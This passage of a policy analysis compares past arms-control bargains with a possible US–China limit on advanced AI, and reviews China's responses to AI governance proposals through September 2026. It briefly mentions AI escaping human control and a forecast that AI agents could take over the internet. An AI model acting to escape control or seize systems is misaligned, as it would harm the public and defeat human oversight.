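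The Soviet Union changed its position on limiting missile defenses after the United States decided to build its own system, with better radars and computers. By 1970 Soviet negotiators were pressing for a treaty that covered only defenses. This reversal is some of the better evidence that a state values a limit more once it expects to fall behind. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Soviet Union was also catching up in offensive missiles and may have felt secure enough to do without defenses.

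The United States, for its part, trailed in land-based long-range missiles. It had 1,054 launchers, while the Soviet Union had about 1,600 built or under construction and was adding more. Washington refused to limit defenses unless Moscow also stopped adding launchers, and in May 1972 the two governments signed agreements on both. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, later reduced to one site. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which left the Soviet Union with more of them. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, an area in which the United States was several years ahead.

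As in 1922, the leading side gave up something that its legislature might not have funded. The American ABM program had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie.

Neither agreement required inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre note that each side relied on its own intelligence to check compliance, which was practical because satellites could detect launch silos and large radars. Satellites eventually detected a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow admitted in 1989 violated the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002 to build a missile defense it prohibited. A trailing state that fears the leader will one day change its mind could reasonably cite this withdrawal.

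### The Soviet Union tries to restrict missile defense, 1986

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The Soviet Union had its own research but was well behind in computers and sensors. Shortly before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told colleagues that a new round of the arms race was beyond Soviet means and that the Soviet Union would lose it, according to notes kept by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev.

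Gorbachev's behavior fit the simplest version of the bargaining argument. He offered to halve long-range nuclear forces, including the heavy missiles in which the Soviet Union was strongest, and to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In exchange, he wanted both sides to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine work on space-based defenses to the laboratory. The restriction would have applied to both countries but constrained the United States much more.

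At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Reagan was willing to wait ten years before deploying a missile defense, but not to confine the research to laboratories. He offered to share the technology once it worked. Gorbachev answered that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. Like the follower in Stafford and Trager's model, he did not believe that a leader would keep honoring an agreement after it had won. The summit ended without a deal.

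Four months later Gorbachev dropped SDI as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating them in December 1987. Soviet scientists had been telling him that decoys and extra warheads would defeat a shield for far less than it cost to build. These countermeasures were not tested, because the United States never deployed the space-based system that the Soviet Union had offered large concessions to stop.

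### What separated acceptance from refusal

| Case | Who trailed, and by how much | Effect of the limit on the gap | Did the trailing side expect to catch up? | What the leader wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 1899 | Russia, in modern field guns and money to buy them; no agreed measure | A freeze | Probably not soon | Freedom to keep arming | The other powers refused |
| Washington, 1922 | Japan, at roughly 60% of American capital-ship strength and with far less industry | A freeze at 60% | The navy minister did not | An end to Japan's building program and its British alliance | Japan signed, then left at the end of 1936 |
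| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The Soviet Union, by nine bombs to none and about four years | A freeze at first, then a ban | Probably, within a few years | Inspection and no veto before it disarmed | The Soviet Union refused |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | The Soviet Union in defensive technology; the United States in missile launchers | A low common ceiling on defenses and a freeze on launchers | Doubtful in defenses | A halt to the Soviet missile buildup | Both signed; the United States left in 2002 |
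| Reykjavik, 1986 | The Soviet Union, in research on space-based defenses; hard to measure | A restraint mainly on the leader | No | Freedom to test outside the laboratory | The United States refused |

The kind of limit only partly explains whether the trailing side accepted it. Japan accepted a freeze and Russia asked for one, but in 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a plan that would have begun with one. The American and Soviet governments both proposed a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about timing because each wanted the other to give up its advantage first. A ban on superintelligence would raise the same problem if China had to declare its data centers before American companies stopped their largest training runs.

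The trailing side's behavior fits its prospects of catching up better than it fits the size of the gap. Russia in 1899, Japan in 1922 and the Soviet Union in 1972 and 1986 all had reason to doubt they could catch up, and all sought or accepted a limit. The Soviet Union refused one in 1946, when it had reason to expect to catch up. If this explanation is right, McGuire is correct that Beijing's expectations matter more than the present size of the gap. But Japan withdrew from the naval limits in the 1930s without any good reason to think it could outbuild the United States. Its new leaders were willing to take risks that Kato Tomosaburo was not.

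The trailing side's pessimism was also not enough to produce an agreement. Russia in 1899 and Gorbachev in 1986 both wanted a limit but failed to get one because the side that was ahead refused, as one would expect from the bargaining argument.

In both signed agreements, each side gave up something where it was ahead in return for limits where it was behind. Japan accepted fewer battleships, and the United States agreed not to build new bases in the western Pacific. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits in the field where it was winning to get limits in the field where it was losing. Russia in 1899 and the Soviet Union in 1946 had nothing to trade. Gorbachev did, but Reagan turned him down. The side that is ahead also has to value what it gets more than what it gives up. Hughes could give up bases that Congress would not pay for, and Nixon could give up a missile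 defense system that the Senate had come close to blocking, but Reagan believed in his missile defense program.

China has no obvious equivalent to offer. It leads in manufacturing and in the supply of rare-earth minerals, which it could exchange for chips or for relief from export controls. But that would be a commercial bargain, without a corresponding limit on Chinese AI. American companies are also paying for most of their country's AI buildout, so the United States would not be giving up something that Congress was already reluctant to fund.

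### Why five cases prove little

Russia or the Soviet Union trailed in four of the five cases, so the pattern may partly reflect how one country's governments behaved. The last two cases also concern the same treaty. Five cases are too few to tell which of the three possible explanations accounts for the pattern, especially since the trailing side's expectations are partly guessed from what it later did.

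A different selection of cases might lead to a different conclusion. Before the First World War, Germany was losing its naval race with Britain and was unlikely to catch up. In 1912 and 1913 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, publicly proposed that both countries stop building battleships for a year, but Germany declined. Many other trailing states never made or received a proposal, and they do not appear in histories of arms control.

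None of the five leading sides thought its own weapon might escape human control. They feared war, bankruptcy or a rival, so they had little reason to stop once they were confident of winning. If an American government came to fear superintelligence itself, it might accept terms that Reagan and the Germans of 1899 had no reason to consider.

### How AI differs from ships and missiles

A battleship took years to build and was impossible to hide. A large data center is nearly as conspicuous, but individual chips are small enough to smuggle. Software is even harder to inspect because, as Lamberth and Scharre observe, a government could change it after the inspectors left, and updating a program is much quicker than building another missile. They suggest continuous monitoring or restrictions built into the chips, but monitoring requires a permanent foreign presence, and both need further technical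 work.

A numerical limit on compute would also lose its meaning faster than the naval limits did. Naval technology improved in the 1920s, but 315,000 tons of battleships remained a recognizable quantity of naval power. A compute cap restricts AI capabilities less as algorithms improve, and Rendall and colleagues warn that this progress will probably allow someone to build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually. A ratio that China accepted today might therefore be a poor guide to the balance ten years later.

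The competition in cruisers and submarines after 1922 suggests that if an agreement capped only training runs, developers would put more effort into whatever it left out, such as better algorithms or running existing models for longer. Loose wording creates similar problems. The Hague declaration on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, and Lamberth and Scharre note that Germany's first large chlorine attack, in 1915, was technically permissible because its troops released the gas from canisters.

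States have sometimes found it easier to renounce weapons that their armed forces did not yet have. Lamberth and Scharre give blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space as examples. This favors a ban on superintelligence, since nobody has it yet and no army depends on it. But those weapons had narrow uses, while AI is closer to electricity in its range of uses. The European powers of the 19th century could agree to restrict certain bullets and gases, but they could not realistically have agreed to give up industry. A ban would have to separate superintelligence from the ordinary AI that both economies want.

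Perhaps the most important difference between these agreements and one on AI is how safe the trailing side would be. Japan could accept 60 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships because the Pacific protected it and its fleet had only to defend nearby waters. The Soviet Union could trail in many weapons as long as enough of its missiles would survive to retaliate. A country that came second to superintelligence might have no comparable protection. That gives China a stronger reason than Japan had to want a ban, but less reason to accept a freeze that left the United States close to superintelligence.

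## China's own record in arms control

China was a weaker nuclear power than the United States or Russia throughout the decades when those two countries negotiated limits on their weapons. In that time it rejected one ban on nuclear tests and signed another, stayed out of nuclear reductions, and proposed a treaty against weapons in space.

### The test ban China rejected, 1963

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground. All three had nuclear weapons, while China was about 15 months away from its first test. The treaty would have preserved China's inferiority by making it harder for China to get the bomb while letting the others keep theirs.

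Part of the purpose of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was to prevent China from developing nuclear weapons. Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to bring China into the treaty for this reason. The Kennedy administration was worried enough about a Chinese bomb to consider preventive military action, according to Gallagher (2019) in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*.

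Beijing explained its refusal to the Americans in Warsaw, where the two countries' ambassadors met although the countries had no diplomatic relations. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) summarizes their conversation of August 7. The Chinese ambassador said the treaty would consolidate the nuclear powers' monopoly, and that it let the United States go on making and testing weapons while restricting the countries those weapons threatened. He called it a "dirty fraud" and objected that a few powers had settled such a question without China, whose Communist government did not yet hold the country's seat at the United Nations.

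China proposed complete nuclear disarmament instead. Premier Zhou Enlai set out the plan in a letter to the world's heads of government, which Peking Review (1963) printed. Every country would stop making, testing, storing and using nuclear weapons, destroy its stocks and close its weapons laboratories. As first steps, governments would:

- dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad;
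- create nuclear-free zones in Asia and the Pacific, Central Europe, Africa and Latin America;
- stop trading in nuclear weapons and the data needed to make them;
- end all nuclear tests, including those underground.

The full plan would have removed China's inferiority by reducing every country's arsenal to zero. Its first steps would also have required far more of the United States than of China, which had no foreign bases to close. Zhou proposed no inspections, although the American ambassador said in Warsaw that disarmament was impossible without verification.

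Ending all tests would have stopped China's own program too, so Beijing was offering to give something up. But the nuclear powers did not accept the plan, so China never had to keep its promise. It exploded its first bomb on October 16, 1964. In a statement that day, now in the Wilson Center's archive, China said it would not have needed nuclear weapons if the world had abolished them.

### The test ban China signed, 1996

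By the 1990s China was taking part in the institutions it had once denounced. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. China had refused to sign it, even though it would have been one of the five, but joined in 1992. In October 1993 it announced that it wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, and negotiations began in Geneva the following January.

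China kept testing nuclear weapons while it negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The United States and Russia had already stopped, and so had France, though it later carried out six more tests. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) reports that China conducted one or two tests a year during the talks. After a test on June 8, 1996, the Foreign Ministry announced that China would conduct one more before September, to ensure the safety of its weapons, and then begin a moratorium. *Letter dated 8 June 1996 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Wang, 1996) conveyed this announcement to the United Nations. China held the last test on July 29 and signed the treaty on September 24, the day it opened for signature.

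The government gave its reasons in a statement attached to Qin's *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (1996). It said it was responding to the appeals of countries without nuclear weapons and taking a concrete step toward disarmament. It also said China had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force".

This treaty also preserved China's inferiority. The United States had conducted 1,050 tests and China 45, and Wu writes that the ban locked China's program at a low technical level, especially in the reliability of its warheads and the design of new ones. Yet in 1996 China signed the kind of limit it had called a fraud in 1963. One difference was that it now had a working deterrent. A country that needs only enough weapons to retaliate can be fairly safe with an arsenal much weaker than its rival's.

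China's demands on verification reflected its weakness. Gallagher recounts that China wanted the treaty's monitoring network to include satellites, because the United States had its own and most other countries would depend on the shared system. China didn't get the satellites. It also pressed for tighter rules on when inspectors could visit a site, fearing that powerful countries would use the visits to spy. Coe and Vaynman's model of inspections predicts this fear.

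China gave up less than it appeared to when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, and neither China nor the United States has done so. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames the delay more on Chinese stubbornness than on India, which refused to sign. China's first monitoring station was not ready for certification until December 2016, twenty years after China signed. China did, however, give up the tests it would need to develop new warheads with confidence.

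### Staying out of nuclear reductions

In 1982, near the peak of the Cold War arms race, China said that if the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals by half and permanently stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would stop as well and join talks on further cuts. Washington and Moscow have since reduced their stockpiles by much more than half, though they have kept improving their weapons, and China still has not joined the reductions.

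China's current condition for joining nuclear disarmament talks is vaguer. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), a white paper, says that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make "drastic and substantive reductions", and that all nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that Beijing has consistently refused to cut its arsenal because the American and Russian ones are so much larger.

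China had an estimated 600 warheads in 2025, about a sixth of the roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile. If every country cut its arsenal by the same percentage, China would still have about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, and it might have too few to be sure that any would survive an attack.

A common ceiling would not have had this effect. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Under the same limit, China could have kept expanding its arsenal for years. Its lack of interest suggests that inferiority was not its only objection. New START also required inspections and data exchanges, and Wu describes a high level of secrecy as part of China's approach to arms control. Secrecy is especially useful to a country with a small arsenal, since an enemy that doesn't know where the missiles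 are can't count on destroying them. The white paper says that each country should decide for itself what to disclose, and that openness about intentions matters most.

China also stayed out of the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. It would have given up an advantage by joining, because it had built many of these missiles while the treaty barred the United States and Russia from having any on land.

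### A treaty against weapons in space

China and Russia submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The treaty would ban countries from placing weapons in space and from using or threatening force against objects there. The white paper calls an arms race in space the gravest threat to space security and a binding treaty the fundamental solution.

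Beijing's other concern is missile defense. In its 1996 statement on testing, it had already asked every country to give up space weapons and any missile defenses that undermined strategic stability. The white paper condemns Golden Dome, an American plan for a missile shield. If the United States struck first and destroyed most of China's missiles, even an imperfect shield might stop the few left.

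The draft would have reduced China's inferiority by keeping American interceptors out of orbit, without banning missiles launched from the ground to destroy satellites. China had tested such a missile in January 2007 by destroying one of its own weather satellites. Washington objected that the draft didn't cover these missiles and provided no means of verification, and it has never been adopted. China was asking for much the same thing as Gorbachev did at Reykjavik, but Gorbachev offered deep cuts in his own missiles in return.

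### Is arms control a tool of the strong?

McGuire's claim that Beijing distrusts arms control rests partly on the views of leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. They have called arms control a "struggle" and asserted that Soviet concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. If Chinese leaders agree, they would see Gorbachev's attempt to negotiate an end to an arms race he was losing as a warning.

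But military strategists don't make Chinese policy, and not every Chinese specialist has drawn that lesson. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, an article for Chinese readers, Wu argues that the US–Soviet talks showed how regular dialogue and openness about new weapons can build confidence and prevent miscalculation. He wants Beijing to learn from those talks.

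McGuire is right that China distrusts arms control. China saw the 1963 treaty as an attempt to keep it from getting the bomb, and was largely correct. Even Wu, who thinks China should change its approach, says that from Beijing's perspective arms control has often been a tool for restraining China. But China still signed the 1996 treaty, which froze a large American advantage, and it has proposed limits itself when they would mainly have restricted others.

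McGuire's second reason for China's skepticism is that its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban only nine months after that crisis. But by Wu's account, China did face nuclear threats, from the United States during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and from the Soviet Union in 1969. The American threats helped persuade Mao to build the bomb. A frightening incident involving AI might likewise lead Beijing to speed up its AI development, especially if it happened while China was behind.

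### The dispute over compliance

McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, while the white paper says that China strictly complies with the more than 20 treaties it has signed or ratified. Neither description fits the whole record.

China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence in its favor. By the end of 2024, international inspectors had made 701 visits to Chinese sites, 508 of them to civilian factories. According to the white paper, no other member has received as many inspections. China's government, though secretive, has let foreigners into its industrial plants for decades under a treaty that applies equally to the United States.

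China's promises on missile exports are the best evidence for McGuire's side. In 1994 it pledged not to export ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, and in 2000 it promised not to help other countries develop such missiles. Gallagher, who is generally sympathetic to China's position, says major questions remained about whether it kept these promises. No inspectors checked whether China complied, and Chinese companies stood to make money by breaking the promises.

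Johnson wrote in 2013 that no country had tested a nuclear weapon after signing the 1996 test-ban treaty. In 2020 the US State Department questioned whether China's activity at its Lop Nur test site was consistent with a complete ban on nuclear explosions. Beijing rejected the accusation. Very small explosions are hard to detect from abroad, and the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it takes effect.

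Some violations were probably not deliberate government policy. Gallagher writes that in the early years of economic reform, the government lacked the motivation, knowledge and legal authority to control what its trading companies exported. China controls its companies much better now, but a limit on AI would still depend on officials knowing what private firms were doing with their chips, including smuggled ones.

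China seems to comply better when a treaty binds everyone and provides for inspections. But a limit on AI would test its compliance much more than the ban on chemical weapons did, because China had little desire to compete in chemical weapons, and the reward for cheating on AI might be enormous.

### Adaptation or learning

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, asked why China joined so many agreements after years of denouncing them. He considered two explanations, adaptation and learning. A government that adapts still sees the world as a contest for power, but joins because it gives up little by doing so and staying out would hurt its image. A government that learns comes to believe that limits on weapons can make it safer. Both may sign the same treaties, but a government that has only adapted is more likely to leave or cheat when a commitment requires it to give up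 a lot.

Many of China's commitments required it to give up little. It joined the ban on biological weapons in 1984, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed it to keep its nuclear arsenal while forbidding most of its neighbors to build one. The 1996 test ban is harder to explain this way, because it required a real military sacrifice.

In *Social States* (2008), Johnston argues that governments sometimes cooperate even when doing so doesn't increase their power. He studied China's behavior in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and looked for three processes. Newcomers may copy other members' behavior, seek their approval and avoid their disapproval, or be persuaded to change their minds. China's decision to sign the test ban best fits the desire for approval, because refusing would have embarrassed China before the developing countries it claimed to speak for. Its own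 statement mentioned their appeals. As Foot explains in a review of the book, a government can act in line with a group's values without changing its own beliefs.

Johnston's answer therefore lies between the two explanations. Concern for its reputation led China to accept commitments that constrained it, but this doesn't show that its leaders had come to see arms control as a source of security. The evidence is limited. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that it comes largely from anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001, and that secrecy makes Chinese security policy hard to study. Johnston also noted counterexamples, such as China's refusal to join the treaty banning landmines.

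China's other decisions are easier to explain. In 1963 it was outside most international institutions, so it had little standing in them to lose. Its space treaty served its military interests and was popular with other governments. It has resisted pressure to reduce its nuclear arsenal, but the pressure has come mainly from the United States, and many countries agree that the largest arsenals should shrink first.

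China's restraint in building nuclear weapons is more puzzling. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (1996), Johnston judged that China already had the technical capacity to double or triple its nuclear force. Yet it had only about 260 warheads in 2015, although no treaty limited the number. Hua (1998) thought Johnston had paid too little attention to China's limited money and technology. The stockpile has more than doubled since 2015, as one would expect if Hua was right and China had been waiting until it could afford more. But China may also have been reacting to better American missile defenses and conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that China's white paper gives little explanation for the buildup.

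### What this suggests about AI limits

China would probably reject a freeze on AI for the reason it gave in 1963, that the leading countries were stopping others after getting what they wanted themselves. Its signing of the 1996 treaty suggests that it might accept a freeze after reaching a level it considered sufficient. For nuclear weapons, that level was the ability to retaliate. The equivalent for AI is less clear, though a government content with "good enough" models might reach it sooner than one that wanted the best. China might also rush to finish its largest training runs before a freeze began, as it did with its last nuclear tests.

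A common ceiling would be easier to accept, but China's indifference to New START shows that room to grow isn't enough to win its agreement. Beijing would probably object to declaring in detail where its chips were, and it might insist that the United States come down to the ceiling before China accepted any inspections. But it might support a shared monitoring system, as it did in the test-ban talks, if it thought American intelligence was much better than its own.

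The United States can slow down and preserve its lead without China's consent, so Beijing's record is less relevant to whether such a slowdown would work. But the record suggests that American restraint in AI could make China more willing to accept other rules, even if the United States kept its lead. Gallagher argues that China has accepted limits when its leaders thought the other nuclear powers were moving toward its own ideas, not when it caught up with them militarily. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after Washington and Moscow had agreed to eliminate their medium-range missiles, cut their long-range forces and withdraw many smaller nuclear weapons from abroad, steps that left both countries far ahead of China. American restraint would probably not have this effect if Washington presented the slowdown as a way to stay ahead.

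A ban on superintelligence comes closest to China's public positions. No country has superintelligence yet, so a ban would not create a privileged group of owners as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. China could support it as a universal rule and gain protection from an American breakthrough. But its support in principle would be weak evidence that it would stop developing the technology. China called for the abolition of nuclear weapons while building its first bomb, and its proposals in 1963 and 2008 did not include the inspections needed to enforce them. Its position on inspectors would therefore be more informative to negotiators than its support for a ban.

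All these predictions date from when China was much weaker. In 1963 it was poor, isolated and excluded from the United Nations. It is now only months behind in AI and can help write the rules. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* finds that the 2025 white paper is much broader than earlier ones, covering space, cyberspace and AI, and that in it China openly states its ambition to shape the rules for them. A government with that much influence has less reason to assume that a treaty is a trap. But it also has a better chance of winning the AI race, so it would lose more by stopping.

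McGuire and Wu disagree about whether weakness makes China more willing to negotiate. McGuire would put China further behind to make it accept limits. Wu thinks pressure confirms Beijing's belief that arms control is a political weapon, and cites the first Trump administration's failed attempt to shame China into nuclear talks in 2020. He expects Chinese strategists to see a shared interest in reducing nuclear risks only once they are confident that their forces could survive a first strike.

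The two test bans support Wu's view, since China refused the first when it was weakest and signed the second when it felt more secure. But they were 33 years apart, and in that time Mao died, the Cold War ended and China opened its economy. China's more recent record gives Wu's view less support. China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly since 2015, and Beijing is still reluctant to discuss even modest steps such as notifying the United States of missile launches.

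## What Beijing has said and done when AI limits were proposed

As far as the public record shows, no government has asked China to sign a cap on AI development, so the evidence of how China might respond is indirect. It consists of China's own proposals since 2023, a few modest agreements with Washington, and Beijing's reaction in September 2026 to an American company's slowdown plan.

### The first initiative and the Geneva talks

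China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the same month that Washington tightened its chip controls. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, describes it as a framework that emphasizes safety, fairness and inclusiveness and asks every country to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. A government could endorse these principles without changing any of its plans to train AI models. The principles also make it easy to criticize the country that leads in AI. In July 2026 the newspaper contrasted them with a report that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, a powerful model made by Anthropic, in offensive cyber missions.

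In November 2023 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency channel, and the two sides agreed to continue the talks in Geneva in 2024. The American delegation hoped to discuss AI that escapes human control, but four people who were there told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed this danger as academic and quickly turned to US export controls.

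China was already short of chips in 2024, but its delegates in Geneva complained about the shortage and did not ask for a limit on both countries. One should expect this from a country that still hopes to win, because more chips might let it catch up, while a limit would at best stop it from losing. A mutual limit becomes the better choice only once the country decides that it won't get the chips. The Geneva talks therefore give some support to McGuire's advice to keep export controls off the agenda.

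Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations for China's attitude. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also said they were not as "AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning they were less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) was coming and would change everything. Loss of control, he said, struck them as abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

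It matters which of Sullivan's explanations is right, because officials who doubted the danger in 2024 may change their minds as models improve, while those who distrust American motives have no reason to trust the United States more when the improved models are American. Sullivan had an interest in finding the Chinese complaint unreasonable, since he helped run the policy it was about, but the official Chinese statements of 2026 express the same distrust.

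The two governments reached one agreement that year. In Peru in November 2024, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". The agreement required little of either side and involved no inspectors. Neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and a shortage of AI chips doesn't affect whether a human makes the decision. So Beijing was willing to accept an American-backed restriction on AI, but one that could not have kept China behind.

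The dialogue then lapsed, and this time the reluctance was mainly American. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue it, but that the new administration favored a more hands-off approach and did not seem particularly interested.

### A forum of China's own

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan and proposed an international organization for AI cooperation. *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025), an article from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, reports that Li wanted countries to weigh progress against security risks and to agree quickly on a common framework. He also warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and cited the short supply of chips and barriers to the movement of skilled people as further problems. At a meeting with representatives of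 more than thirty countries, including Russia, Germany and South Korea, a deputy foreign minister offered Shanghai as the organization's headquarters.

Xi promoted the idea himself that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, which Trump had already left. He said that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could set governance rules and help make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026, 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said this had given developing countries more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, according to its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026).

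China is the leader in this organization, and most other members trail it in AI. It can offer them cheap open models and technical training, and in return it gets support for its view that AI should spread and nobody should hoard it. The organization cannot slow American AI, because the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. Li's complaints suggest that Beijing would prefer to remedy its lag through wider access to chips and talent.

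Xi took the same message to New Delhi in September 2026, where he proposed that the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and others) set up a shared community for open-source AI. This would be hard to reconcile with a strict limit, because once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it and train it further, and no government can recall it. If China promised open models to dozens of friendly countries, it would also have to justify to them any cap or ban it later accepted.

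### Alarm over Mythos

American interest in talks returned in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that officials and companies saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and hospital systems. Anthropic restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. Even then, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything.

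The visit does not seem to have settled the matter. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) dates the agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel to September.

The reaction to Mythos in China is also some of the best evidence that people there expect to lose to the United States. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". He said leaders of China's top AI companies had complained for months that they lacked computing power, and some had said they might never catch up with their American competitors. The Chinese companies were also short of money. OpenAI was worth close to $800 billion at the time, while leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public were worth about $20 billion.

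The bargaining argument requires this pessimism to come from the people who decide what China signs, but it comes from company executives, whose complaints about a chip shortage can also be a way of asking for more chips. According to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing presented itself as the weaker party in past negotiations, including those over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and obtained easier terms. If it hopes to do so again, it has a reason to sound pessimistic whatever it believes.

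### Amodei's proposal

The closest thing to a test came four months later, on Saturday, September 12, 2026, when Amodei published his essay proposing to slow the development of the most advanced models to give society time to manage the risks. He predicted that unless researchers slowed down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call that weekend. Amodei accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

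But Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his demand that the United States "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad and their distillation of American models. Beijing was certain to oppose these restrictions, whatever it thought of the slowdown.

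The Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's official newspaper, People's Daily, and is usually blunter than Chinese diplomats, published its editorial the next day. It granted that the essay looked like a rational statement about safety but called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China", as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports, and "in essence, a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial as saying that Amodei's real aims were "to attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

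*Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that the editorial's main accusation was that Amodei wanted to strangle China's AI development first, to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. As evidence, the editorial listed his proposals on chips, chipmaking equipment, distillation, and tighter security at AI companies to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

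That summary is hostile but not unfair, since Amodei does expect tighter controls to lengthen the American lead. It describes McGuire's maximum pressure even better. Both men hope that a weaker China will be easier to deal with. Chinese readers of the Global Times learned of this plan before any American official had offered China a limit, which may make Beijing suspicious of the first offer it receives.

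In the passages that these outlets quote, the newspaper claims that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", and it does not argue that slowing AI would be a mistake. Chinese officials had dismissed the danger of losing control in 2024. The editorial may have mentioned it only as a convenient argument against the Americans, but a party newspaper now treats it as a danger its readers will recognize.

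### What the foreign ministry said

On September 14, 2026, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down, and about Amodei's warning of a Chinese advantage. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026) gives the full three-sentence reply. Guo called AI "a consequential technology for the wellbeing of all humanity" and asked everyone to work together on the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" and benefit nobody.

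Guo did not say whether AI should slow down, and he probably avoided answering deliberately. The reporter's question gave him an easy opportunity to reject a slowdown, but he criticized fear-mongering and confrontation instead. His call for joint development suggests some opposition to a pause, but Chinese officials usually say much the same about AI.

Stan's headline attributes the Cold War phrase to "Beijing", though it came from the newspaper, so a reader could easily conclude that the Chinese government had rejected a slowdown.

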